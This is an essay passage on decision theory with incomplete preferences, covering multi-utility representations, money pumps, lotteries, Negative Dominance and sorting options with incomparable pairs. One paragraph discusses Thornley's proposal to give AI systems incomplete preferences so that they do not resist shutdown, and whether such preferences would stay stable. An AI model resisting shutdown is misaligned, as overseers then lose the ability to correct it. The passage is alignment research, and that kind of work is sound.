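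Any function that gives A⁺ a higher number than A must put B above A or below A⁺, so reading the ranking from the numbers produces a strict comparison that does not exist. We can keep one function and draw fewer conclusions from its numbers, or we can use more than one function.

### A function that cannot be read backwards

A Richter–Peleg function gives equally good options the same number and better options a higher number, but it may give incomparable options any numbers. One example is the sum of the two scores, which is 4 for A, 4 for B and 4.1 for A⁺. Two options with the same number may therefore be equally good or incomparable, and an option with a higher number may be better than the other or incomparable to it.

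The function is still useful for choosing. An option with the highest number is always undominated, because any better option would have a higher number. But other options may be undominated too. Maximizing the sum over the menu {A⁺, B} selects only A⁺, although A⁺ is not better than B. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, prove that if a ranking has any Richter–Peleg function, then for each menu it has one whose top options are exactly the undominated ones. In the example, no single function does this for every menu. It would have to give B the same number as A⁺ for {A⁺, B} and the same number as A for {A, B}, but A⁺ must have a higher number than A.

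Scientists often use such a function as if it gave the whole ranking. In *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, Hack (2023) discusses Shannon entropy, the standard measure of a probability distribution's uncertainty. Hack compares distributions by how well a gambler could do by betting on the likeliest outcome, on the likeliest two, and so on. One distribution is at least as uncertain as another if none of these bets has a better chance of winning under it than under the other. If three outcomes have probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the best single bet wins with probability 2/3 and the best pair with probability 5/6. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the chances are 1/2 and 1. Neither distribution is at least as uncertain as the other, but the first has an entropy of about 1.25 bits and the second only 1 bit.

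### Extending Debreu's theorem

Every ranking of a countable set, even an incomplete one, has a Richter–Peleg function, because the formula with weights still gives better options higher numbers and equally good options the same number. A ranking of an uncountable set may have no such function. For example, the lexical ordering of the plane is complete, so a Richter–Peleg function for it would be a utility function, and it has no utility function.

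Debreu's separation condition is also sufficient for an incomplete ranking to have a Richter–Peleg function, but it is not necessary. Suppose the options are all pairs of real numbers, compared on both criteria as above. For every real number r, (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), and only pairs that begin with r lie between them. So no countable set can separate all these comparisons, yet the sum of the two scores is a Richter–Peleg function.

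Gorno and Monteiro therefore separate options with groups instead of single options. Whenever x is better than y, there must be a group such that x is at least as good as some member and y is not better than any member. The groups may not overlap, and no member of a group may be better than another member of the same group. If a member of one group is better than a member of another, no member of the second may be better than any member of the first. For pairs of real numbers, we can use one group for each fraction q, containing all the pairs whose sum is q. If q lies between r and r + 1, its group separates (r, 1) from (r, 0), because (r, 1) is better than the member (r, q − r), and (r, 0) has too low a sum to be better than any member.

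A ranking has a Richter–Peleg function exactly when countably many such groups separate it, possibly after we add new options. For complete rankings, this is Debreu's condition. New options are needed, for example, when the options are the countable ordinals, each with a different real number as its score, and one ordinal is better than another if it comes earlier and has a higher score. The score is a Richter–Peleg function. Within a group, later ordinals must have higher scores, and only countably many ordinals can have steadily rising real scores, so every group is countable. Countably many groups therefore contain only countably many ordinals in total, and some ordinal comes after all of them. Among the uncountably many ordinals after that one, some x is better than some y. But x is at least as good as only itself and some later ordinals, none of which is in any group, so the groups don't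 separate x from y.

### Several functions

A multi-utility representation is a set of functions such that one option is at least as good as a second exactly when every function assigns the first at least as high a number as the second. The two criteria in the opening example form such a set.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A⁺ | 3.1 | 1 |

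A⁺ is better than A because its number is higher on the first function and equal on the second. B is incomparable with both because one function ranks it above them and the other ranks it below. Two options are equally good only if their numbers are equal on every function. The set of functions therefore represents the whole ranking, including which pairs are incomparable.

Every ranking has a representation of this kind. In *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities*, Bosi, Estevan and Raventós (2024) credit this result to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. One such representation has a function for each option z that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y assigns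 1 to y and 0 to x.

These functions are Chipman's yes-or-no questions without an order of priority. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) points out that together they can represent even complete rankings that no single utility function can. For the lexical plane, no two of the functions put any pair of options in opposite orders, but capturing every strict comparison requires uncountably many functions.

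If countably many functions are enough to represent the ranking, we can combine them into a single Richter–Peleg function. We rescale each function so that its values lie between 0 and 1, multiply the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on, and add the results. But a ranking can have a Richter–Peleg function even when no countable set of functions represents it. For example, if all the subsets of the real line are incomparable with one another, a constant is a Richter–Peleg function. A countable set of functions that represented this ranking would have to give each subset a different list of values, and there are more subsets than countable lists of real numbers.

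Hack gives a condition under which countably many functions are enough. Some countable set of options must separate the ranking in Debreu's sense. Whenever x and y are incomparable, the set must also contain an option d such that d is incomparable with x and y is at least as good as d. For each d in the set, one function gives 1 to the options at least as good as d and 0 to the rest, and another gives 1 to the options better than d and 0 to the rest. Together these functions represent the ranking. The condition is not necessary, since the pairs of real numbers violate it but need only two functions.

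If countably many continuous functions represent a ranking, at least one of the bundles a consumer can afford is also sure to be undominated. The functions' weighted sum is continuous too, so it reaches a maximum on the set of affordable bundles, and any bundle that maximizes it is undominated. For bundles of finitely many divisible goods, a theorem of Vladimir Levin's guarantees a continuous representation if the ranking is *closed*, meaning that "at least as good as" still holds in the limit when both options change gradually. A result in *Normally preordered spaces and utilities* (Minguzzi 2011) implies that countably many functions are enough in this case.

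Finding finitely many continuous functions that are each Richter–Peleg functions is much harder. In *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*, Bosi and Zuanon discuss a theorem that on a connected set, any ranking with such a representation is complete, unless it has no strict comparisons. With the pairs of real numbers, if finitely many continuous functions all gave A⁺ a higher number than A, they would still do so after a small enough change to A⁺. But (3.1, 0.999) is already incomparable with A. An infinite set of functions avoids the problem, such as nx + y and x + ny for every positive whole number n.

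### How many functions are needed

In 1941 Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined the *dimension* of an ordering as the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on the comparisons in that ordering and on no others. For a finite set, this is also the smallest number of utility functions in a multi-utility representation.

Suppose a buyer compares cars by n ≥ 3 crash tests and counts one car as at least as good as another exactly when it passes every test that the other passes. For each test i, let car aᵢ pass only that test and car bᵢ fail only that test. Then bᵢ is better than every a car except aᵢ, and all other pairs of these cars are incomparable.

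These 2n cars need n functions. Because aᵢ and bᵢ are incomparable, some function must give aᵢ a higher number than bᵢ. No function can do this for two different tests i and j, since bᵢ is better than aⱼ and bⱼ is better than aᵢ:

u(aᵢ) > u(bᵢ) ≥ u(aⱼ) > u(bⱼ) ≥ u(aᵢ)

The number for aᵢ would have to be larger than itself. No choice of scores can therefore replace the n tests with fewer than n functions. For three tests, these three rankings are enough:

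| Ranking | Order from worst to best |
|---|---|
| First | a₂, a₃, b₁, a₁, b₂, b₃ |
| Second | a₁, a₃, b₂, a₂, b₁, b₃ |
| Third | a₁, a₂, b₃, a₃, b₁, b₂ |

This is the worst possible case, because Hiraguchi proved in the 1950s that the dimension of an ordering of four or more options is at most half the number of options. A million options can therefore need up to 500,000 functions. A table of their values would have 500 billion entries, about as many as a list of every comparison between two options.

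If the ranking comes from ten criteria, however, ten functions are enough for any number of options, so size alone does not make a set difficult to represent. But extra criteria also tend to leave more options undominated (see the section on pairwise comparison).

For uncountable sets, dimension can be misleading. The lexical plane has dimension 1 because it is already complete, but representing it requires uncountably many utility functions. Hack therefore proposes counting only complete, tie-free rankings that have a utility function. Countably many of these rankings are enough exactly when countably many utility functions are enough, but the number of rankings needed can still be very different from the number of functions. Suppose one nonzero real number is at least as good as another if the first is at least as far from zero and is not negative when the second is positive. Two functions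 represent this ranking, one for distance and one for sign. But the distance function ties every number with its negative, and breaking all those ties would create uncountably many jumps, as in Fishburn's ranking of the numbers from −1 to 1. Hack proves that infinitely many tie-free rankings with utility functions are necessary.

### Lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted the completeness axiom, and Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok dropped it in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). Suppose a ranking of lotteries is transitive and closed and satisfies independence, and that there are finitely many prizes (or, more generally, that the prizes form a compact metric space). They showed that there is then a set of utility functions on the prizes such that one lottery is at least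 as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

When there are finitely many prizes, the proof is geometric. To compare two lotteries, we write each as a list of probabilities and subtract the second list from the first. By independence, whether the first lottery is at least as good as the second depends only on this difference. The differences for which it is at least as good can be added together or multiplied by positive numbers, so they form a convex cone. The cone is closed because the ranking is closed. Any closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, and the coefficients of each boundary give one utility function.

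The traveller in the earlier example ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Suppose two functions represent her ranking, both with Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, but with Bangkok at 0.6 on one and 0.8 on the other. She prefers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is above 80%, and prefers Bangkok if it is below 60%. In between, the lottery and Bangkok are incomparable. No lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok, so her ranking violates the form of the continuity axiom used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The new theorem therefore requires the ranking to be closed instead.

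The theorem does not extend to lexical priority. If every positive chance of the higher value is better than a sure amount of the lower one, then every utility function in the set must assign that chance at least as high an expected utility as the sure amount. As the chance shrinks to zero, its expected utility approaches the utility of getting nothing, so the set would wrongly rank getting nothing at least as high as getting the lower amount. No set of expected utilities can therefore represent lexical expected value, although a large enough set of ordinary utility functions can represent the lexical plane.

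Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker form of continuity would be enough. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that one natural candidate is not. It requires only that "at least as good as" still hold in the limit when we gradually change the odds between two fixed lotteries. This is enough when there are finitely many prizes, but with infinitely many, some rankings satisfy both this condition and independence and still cannot be represented by expected utilities.

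Different sets of utility functions can represent the same ranking. The ranking stays the same if we multiply any function in a set by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add to the set any weighted average of its members. Two sets represent the same ranking exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same functions from both. The traveller's ranking fixes only the ends of the range of values for Bangkok, 0.6 and 0.8, so we could add a function with Bangkok at 0.7, or at any other value in that range, without changing any comparison.

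### Do the functions explain the gaps?

The functions can seem like parts of the person. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete ranking as the unanimous judgement of several complete ones, and mentions decision-makers that actually consist of several agents. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) applies the model to a group and a planner who acts for it. Each member reserves judgement when two of that member's own utility functions conflict, and the planner does the same.

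If a committee acts only when its members are unanimous, the utility functions do explain the gaps in its ranking, because each function belongs to someone whose preferences we could find out separately. The parent who follows her children's unanimous judgements is similar. But we cannot infer such a committee from the ranking alone. Two members who put Bangkok at 0.6 and 0.8 produce the same ranking as three who put it at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so we could not tell how many "selves" the traveller has even from a complete record of her comparisons.

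Evren and Ok's proof gives a more general reason for doubt. It builds the functions from the ranking, so every transitive ranking has a representation, whatever caused its gaps. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, avoids an arbitrary choice of functions by taking all those that never give a better option a lower number. For the opening example, these are all the ways to assign numbers to A, B and A⁺ in which the number for A⁺ is at least as high as A's. When there are finitely many options, this set gives back exactly the original ranking, and linear programming can be used to work with it. But it contains only what the ranking already did. (Aryal also infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that every incomplete ranking has at least one utility function, but for uncountable sets the complete extension may not have one.)

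The representation is also compatible with rival explanations of hard choices. Suppose one function ranks music above law and another ranks law above music. They could represent two permissible preferences, as in Rabinowicz's account of parity, or two acceptable ways to make a vague "better" precise. The functions are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which account is right.

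A set of functions can make the gaps in a ranking look more sharply defined than they are. The traveller's judgement changes abruptly at 60% and 80%, but someone who cannot compare two cities is unlikely to know exactly where her uncertainty begins. I think a multi-utility representation explains an incomplete ranking only if there is separate evidence for its functions, such as measured criteria or the preferences of real committee members. Without such evidence, a small set can still be useful if it correctly predicts comparisons not used to construct it, which a set with a separate function for every option cannot do.

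## Choosing when the ranking has gaps

Choosing the option with the highest number works for someone with a utility function, but a person who cannot rank a career in music against one in law needs a different rule. Neither career is at least as good as the other, so she cannot choose between them by looking for an option that is at least as good as every alternative.

Amartya Sen calls that rule optimization. He contrasts it with maximization, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires only that no alternative be better than the chosen option. Such an option is undominated, and every finite menu with a transitive ranking contains one. We can start with any option and keep moving to a better one as long as there is one. Transitivity prevents a return to an earlier option, so on a finite menu the process must end at an undominated option.

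Let A be the music career, A⁺ the same career with slightly better pay, and B the law career. From a menu of all three, Sen's rule permits A⁺ and B but not A. It also permits B when B is paired with A alone or with A⁺ alone. If A and B were equally good, the rule would permit B when paired with A but not when paired with A⁺.

Chang thinks this rule permits too much. On her view, which she calls comparativism, only a positive relation between the options can justify a choice. If the two careers are on a par, the person may rationally choose either. If they are incomparable even in Chang's narrow sense, no choice between them is rational, although the person still has to do something. Raz disagrees, because he thinks the good reasons for each career justify choosing either one. Chang's view is easier to accept if few options are incomparable in her narrow sense, as she believes.

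### Swapping into something worse

A more practical problem with Sen's rule is that it permits a series of swaps that leaves a person worse off. Suppose she has A⁺. The rule permits her to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. A is worse than A⁺, although in neither swap did she accept an option worse than the one she had. She should also be willing to pay a little to swap A for A⁺, which would leave her where she began but with less money.

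Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Someone with circular preferences can lose money in the same way, but her preferences require her to make every swap, whereas the person with an incomplete ranking is free to keep A⁺ when offered B. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, therefore remark that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. Still, it seems wrong for a rule of rational choice to permit such a loss.

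One reply is that constantly switching careers defeats the purpose of having a career. Success usually takes years of commitment, and a person who has chosen music may come to value it more. But this reply doesn't help with goods that people can swap at no cost, such as holiday vouchers.

John Broome argues that someone who chooses law over music also decides on law over any worse career in music. If she later takes a worse music career, she has changed her mind. Broome sees nothing irrational in this as long as she repudiates her earlier choice, even if she ends up worse off. Her position would be puzzling only if she endorsed both choices at once. His argument may explain why the sequence of swaps need not be irrational, but it does not prevent the loss.

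Chang's reply gives the person a reason to refuse the last swap. When two options are on a par, the reasons the options themselves provide do not settle the choice. Chang thinks the person can then commit to one option, and that this creates a new reason to choose it and to stick with it later. If she commits to law when she gives up A⁺, she has a reason not to swap law for A. But this protects her only if she commits, and she might pick law without doing so.

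In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a policy that does not depend on her attitude to her earlier choices. Under it, she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A⁺ when she took B, so she must now refuse A.

The policy makes her choices depend on her past. Two people with the same ranking may both have B and be offered A, but only the one who once had A⁺ must refuse it. Anyone who thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still available will object. But if Broome is right that choosing B over A⁺ is also a decision against A, her past gives her a reason to refuse A.

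### Does avoiding losses complete the ranking?

One reader objected that Thornley's policy gradually completes a person's ranking. Once she has turned down A⁺ for B, she acts as if B were better than A. Thornley agreed that the policy has this tendency, but said the person's preferences would become complete only after she had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

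Some gaps can remain however many offers she gets. Let B⁺ be a slightly better version of B that is incomparable with both A and A⁺. Once she has turned down A⁺ and B⁺ at different times, she will never choose A or B, but she can switch between A⁺ and B⁺ forever. The policy amounts to applying Sen's rule to all the options she has ever had, instead of only to those she has now.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that people with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them in advance. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one.

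| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni with some other probability. They choose these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both expect to gain.

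The same kind of gain may be available whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both, as in the small improvement argument. If a finite ranking contains no such triple, we can treat all incomparable options as ties and represent the ranking with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people or systems with incomplete preferences will tend to replace them with complete ones. They acknowledge that John and David might not agree on a contract if they expect different offers. Wentworth also accepts that there may be nothing to gain if a necessary exchange never becomes available, for example because some choices are irreversible.

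Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down, a plan that would be harder to carry out if such preferences were unstable. He replies that John and David lose out only because they consider each exchange on its own. If they knew that they could later exchange anchovy for pepperoni, they could accept anchovy for that reason and would not need a contract. If they didn't know, they would never notice what they had missed, so missing it would give them no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth answers that people often plan ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley then suggests treating accepting anchovy as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that they will be offered pepperoni, and they would accept it with probability *p*, then accepting anchovy gives them pepperoni with probability 0.5*p* and anchovy otherwise.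 They can compare this lottery with mushroom and avoid choosing whichever is worse.

That works for each decision as it arises, but planning ahead can give a different result. Suppose a person is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between A⁺ and B. Here are two possible plans.

| | Choice from A and B | Choice from A⁺ and B | Overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A | B | Half A, half B |
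| Plan 2 | B | A⁺ | Half B, half A⁺ |

Each choice in Plan 1 is permissible when it arises. But Plan 2 gives the same chance of B, with A⁺ in place of A, so its overall chances are better. If she judges plans by their overall chances, she must reject Plan 1.

This example is an instance of a general result. Suppose that finitely many utility functions represent her ranking of lotteries, and that she can choose any of finitely many plans or randomize among them. If no available plan is at least as good as hers on every function and better on at least one, then her plan maximizes the expected value of some weighted sum of the functions. Her planned behaviour is therefore consistent with a single utility function, but her ranking does not determine which one, since she could equally well have chosen a plan that fits different weights. So Wentworth and Lorell are right about people who plan all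 their possible choices together, but people who decide case by case can keep the gaps in their rankings by following Thornley's policy.

However, Plan 2 is better only if overall chances are what matters. If she has to choose between A and B, Plan 1 gives her A and Plan 2 gives her B. If she has to choose between A⁺ and B, Plan 1 gives her B and Plan 2 gives her A⁺. Both pairs are incomparable, so Plan 2 does not give her anything better than Plan 1 does in either case.

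### A coin flip with a small bonus

Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises the same problem with a simpler case. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) presents the case as a choice between two closed boxes, one larger than the other. A fair coin has determined which box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday (A) and which contains a voucher for a beach holiday (B). The larger box also contains a dollar, which is not enough to make either holiday better than the other.

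| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A⁺ | B⁺ |
| Regular box | B | A |

The larger box gives an even chance of A⁺ or B⁺, and the regular box gives an even chance of A or B. Any utility function *u* that represents the value of the extra dollar therefore favours the larger box, whichever holiday it ranks higher:

½*u*(A⁺) + ½*u*(B⁺) > ½*u*(A) + ½*u*(B)

Hare cautiously concludes that we should take the larger box.

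Comparing the boxes state by state gives no reason to prefer the larger one. If the coin landed heads, the larger box contains A⁺ and the regular one contains B. If it landed tails, they contain B⁺ and A. The contents are incomparable in both cases, so the chooser knows in advance that she would have no preference if she could see inside both boxes. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that the chooser is therefore free to take either box, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield.

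Francis and Gustafsson reply that we should not always share the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose one gamble pays A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A⁺ on tails. Someone who doesn't yet know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though she knows she would prefer one of them if she found out.

They also explain how the larger box can be better overall even if its contents are not better in either state. Suppose the prizes are careers, and that law pays more but poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives poetry on heads and law on tails, and adds a dollar to the salary either way. Both gambles give an even chance of poetry, so they are equally good for fulfilment. The second is better for money because of the extra dollar, so it is better in one of the two respects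 that matter and equally good in the other.

Comparing overall chances also has a cost. Consider three gambles with three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A⁺ | B | A |
| Y | A | A⁺ | B |
| Z | B | A | A⁺ |

X is better than Y in State 1, and their prizes are incomparable in the other two states. Suppose we slightly improve Y's prizes in States 2 and 3 to A⁺⁺ and B⁺, which are still incomparable with X's. Y now has better overall chances than X, so anyone who goes by overall chances must choose Y, even though X is better in State 1 and isn't worse in any state. Doody finds it implausible that choosing X in a case like this would be irrational.

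Without those improvements, all three gambles have the same overall chances. X is sometimes better than Y and never worse, and the same is true of Y against Z and Z against X. If we had to prefer a gamble whenever it is sometimes better and never worse, our preferences would go in a circle. Doody avoids this by claiming only that we may choose such a gamble, not that we must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson think that Doody's reasons for the permission also support the preference. The circle is a good reason to doubt state-by-state comparison, because it arises from the same incomparable prizes that seemed to make the comparison appealing.

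### Negative Dominance

A principle called Negative Dominance holds that one lottery is better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second. The larger box meets this condition when compared with the regular box, since one of its possible prizes, A⁺, is better than A, a possible prize in the regular box.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that even a principle as weak as Negative Dominance causes problems. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks, and how much she values an extra one of either doesn't depend on how many of each she already has. But she cannot say whether it is worth losing two of one to gain four of the other. In a coin-flip game, she would gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles on heads, and gain four marbles and lose two matchsticks on tails. She does not prefer either result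 to what she has, so by Negative Dominance playing is not better for her than refusing. Yet on average she would gain one marble and one matchstick by playing.

Lederman at first thinks that Mira should ignore the average, because it hides the fact that she will always gain one thing at the expense of the other. But the independence axiom, together with a weak assumption about games that involve only marbles or only matchsticks, implies that she should play. Suppose she is indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks, and to an even chance of winning or losing four marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent to a game with equal chances of these four results, with matchsticks listed first:

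(4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4)

If we add four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the fourth, the game becomes better than not playing:

(4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4)

Two of these results include a gain of four matchsticks, and an even chance of those two is as good for Mira as their average, (4, −2). The other two include a gain of four marbles, and their average is (−2, 4). Replacing each pair with its average gives the original coin-flip game, so she should prefer to play it.

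Lederman has also developed a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and rejects independence. This is a considerable drawback, because independence is one of the conditions that allow a set of expected utilities to represent an incomplete ranking of lotteries.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. In their example, someone can accept a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or take a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so she should prefer the certain package if each extra dollar is worth the same to her as the last, and likewise each extra day. Yet she may be unable to rank that package against either of the others. Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance depends too much on whether one outcome is better overall, and too little on the salary and holidays that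 make it better.

### Lotteries that affect two people

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (earlier titled *Share the Sugar*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue that no two lives are incomparable. Let A and B now be supposedly incomparable lives, such as a musician's and a lawyer's, and let A⁺ be a slightly better version of A. A fair coin determines which lives two people will have.

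| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B | A⁺ | B |
| Second person | B | A | A | B |

The argument's other main principle is Personal Good. Suppose that each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries. If one lottery gives everyone at least as good overall chances as the other, and gives someone better ones, Personal Good implies that it is better. The second person has an even chance of A or B in both lotteries. The first person has an even chance of A or B in Lottery 1, but of A⁺ or B in Lottery 2. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

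Negative Dominance implies instead that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1, because neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Lottery 1 yields (A, B) or (B, A), and Lottery 2 yields (A⁺, A) or (B, B). The outcomes (B, B) and (A, B) differ only in whether the first person has life B or life A, so if these lives are incomparable, the two outcomes seem to be incomparable too. The same reasoning applies to (B, B) and (B, A), and to (A, A) compared with each outcome of Lottery 1. A small enough improvement should not change this, so (A⁺, A) is also incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1.

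The outcome (A⁺, A) is better than (A, B) for the first person and not worse for the second. Tarsney and colleagues argue that we can't infer from this that it is better overall, because such inferences lead to cycles. If an outcome were always better when it was better for someone and worse for nobody, (A⁺, B) would be better than (A, A⁺), which would be better than (B⁺, A), which would be better than (B, B⁺), which would be better than (A⁺, B). We can infer that an outcome is better overall only if it is at least as good for everyone, not merely worse for nobody.

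The argument also covers other sources of incomparability. Some philosophers think that adding a person to the population can make the new outcome incomparable with the old one. To cover their view, we let B stand for not existing. Others think that there is no exact rate at which equality compensates for lower total welfare. To cover this view, we replace the two people with two groups, and the lives A and B with two ways of distributing welfare within a group. We must still assume that changing one group's distribution from A to B always makes the outcomes incomparable, or at least does so in this example.

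Defenders of incomparability might find it strange that principles about lotteries could determine how two careers compare. Tarsney and colleagues take this worry seriously, and they also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict even without incomparability, if there is no limit on how many people might exist. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance that only one person exists, with a welfare of −1. There is a 2/9 chance that she has a welfare of 1 but two more people exist with −1 each, a 4/27 chance that these three have 1 each and four more have −1 each, and so on. Total welfare is always −1, yet each person has a 2/3 chance of a welfare of 1 if she exists. If we reverse all the signs, total welfare is always 1, but this chance falls to 1/3. Personal Good implies that the lottery with the negative total is better, but if we rank outcomes by total welfare, Negative Dominance implies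 that it is not. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions, which makes it easier to believe that the same principle fails with only two people.

Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. Suppose one lottery has an even chance of giving both people a welfare of 1 or both 0, while another gives slightly more than 1 to one person, chosen at random, and 0 to the other. These egalitarians may prefer the equal lottery, but Personal Good implies that the unequal lottery is better, because it gives each person the same chance of slightly more welfare. We can probably change the example so that a concern for equality gives no reason to reject Personal Good. If we make a life in Lottery 1 slightly worse instead of making one in Lottery 2 slightly better, Lottery 2 always gives both people the same life.

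People who compare options state by state have a different reason to reject Personal Good. For them, the second person's prospects are not equally good in the two lotteries, since she gets B instead of A if the coin lands one way and A instead of B if it lands the other. They can therefore keep Negative Dominance, which follows from their view. But they have to deny that Lottery 2 is better, even though the only difference in anyone's overall chances is an improvement for the first person.

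Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would do better to give up Negative Dominance. Johan Gustafsson's theory of population ethics already violates that principle while satisfying Personal Good. Giving up Negative Dominance is especially natural for people who believe that A and B have a ranking but that it is indeterminate. If A is at least as good as B, then (A⁺, A) is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1. If B is better than A, then (B, B) is better than both. Either way, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than some outcome of Lottery 1, but it is indeterminate which outcome of Lottery 2 that is. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that Negative Dominance may seem plausible only because it is easily confused with a weaker principle, which requires a better outcome on every acceptable way of completing the ranking but allows that outcome to differ from one completion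 to another.

This response gives up the least, because the job example is already a reason to doubt Negative Dominance. But it means we can't compare options only state by state. A person who compares overall chances instead must reject Plan 1, even though she could have made each of its choices if that choice had arisen on its own. She can keep the gap between A and B in her ranking, but if she plans ahead, her choices will fit a ranking without that gap.

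## Ranking many options by comparing them in pairs

The choices in the previous section involved a handful of options, and the person already knew how they compared. With a thousand options, she first has to find this out, usually by comparing two at a time. The work required depends on how many pairs are incomparable. If she tries to decide those pairs by counting the criteria that favour each option, the result may not be a ranking.

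### Sorting a complete ranking

A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, but if the ranking is complete and transitive, we don't need to compare most of them directly. We can build a sorted list by adding one option at a time. We compare the new option with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each comparison halves the number of places where it could go, so even the last option needs at most 10 comparisons, and the whole list takes at most 8,977.

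No method can do much better. A thousand options without ties can be in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1 different orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining orders possible. Finding the right order can therefore take at least 8,530 comparisons. Finding only the best option takes just 999, because we can keep the winner of each comparison and compare it with the next option.

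These savings depend on trusting every answer. If the person misjudges the first comparison for a new option, that option ends up in the wrong half of the list, and no later question about it will reveal the mistake. The inconsistent answers about holiday packages suggest that such mistakes are common, and the next section covers methods that allow for them.

### Sorting with incomparable pairs

Learning that two options are incomparable saves much less work, because incomparability is not transitive. In the worst case, no two options are comparable, and we have to check all 499,500 pairs. If we skipped one pair, one of its options could be better than the other without contradicting any of our answers.

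Most incomplete rankings are easier than this. The *width* of a ranking is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable options, so a complete ranking without ties has width 1. Robert Dilworth proved that we can always divide the options in a ranking of width w into w chains, where every two options in the same chain are comparable. To place a new option, we search each chain twice by repeated halving, once for the lowest member that is better than the new option and once for the highest member that is worse. Any members in between are incomparable with it. If a thousand options form ten chains of a hundred, each search takes about 7 comparisons, so placing a new option takes about 140 and ranking all thousand takes at most about 140,000.

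*Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) gives a method that needs fewer comparisons. With n options, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to wn log n in the simple method and n(log n + w) in this one. The method adjusts its searches so that a placement takes few comparisons if it adds little information about the ranking, and more if it rules out many possibilities. No method can improve on this number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. However, a computer may need a very long time to work out which comparison to make next, so the method is most useful when comparisons are expensive, for example when each one requires an experiment on two strains of bacteria.

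They also show that finding only the undominated options takes a number of comparisons proportional to wn. (They look for the options at the bottom of the ranking, but the problem is the same at the top.) If the width is large, this is nearly as much work as finding the whole ranking.

We can store the result as w numbers for each option. We number the members of each chain from the bottom up, and record for each option x the highest position in each chain that x equals or beats, or 0 if there is none. If x is at least as good as y, all of x's numbers are at least as high as y's. Conversely, if all of x's numbers are at least as high as y's, then in the chain that contains y, x equals or beats some member at y's position or above, so x is at least as good as y. The w numbers therefore form a multi-utility representation, and a ranking's order dimension is never greater than its width. For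 a thousand options in ten chains, we need to store only 10,000 numbers.

### How many options are undominated

The width tends to be large when options differ on many criteria. Suppose n options have random scores on d independent criteria, with no ties, and one option is better than another only if it scores higher on every criterion. Let U(n, d) be the average number of undominated options.

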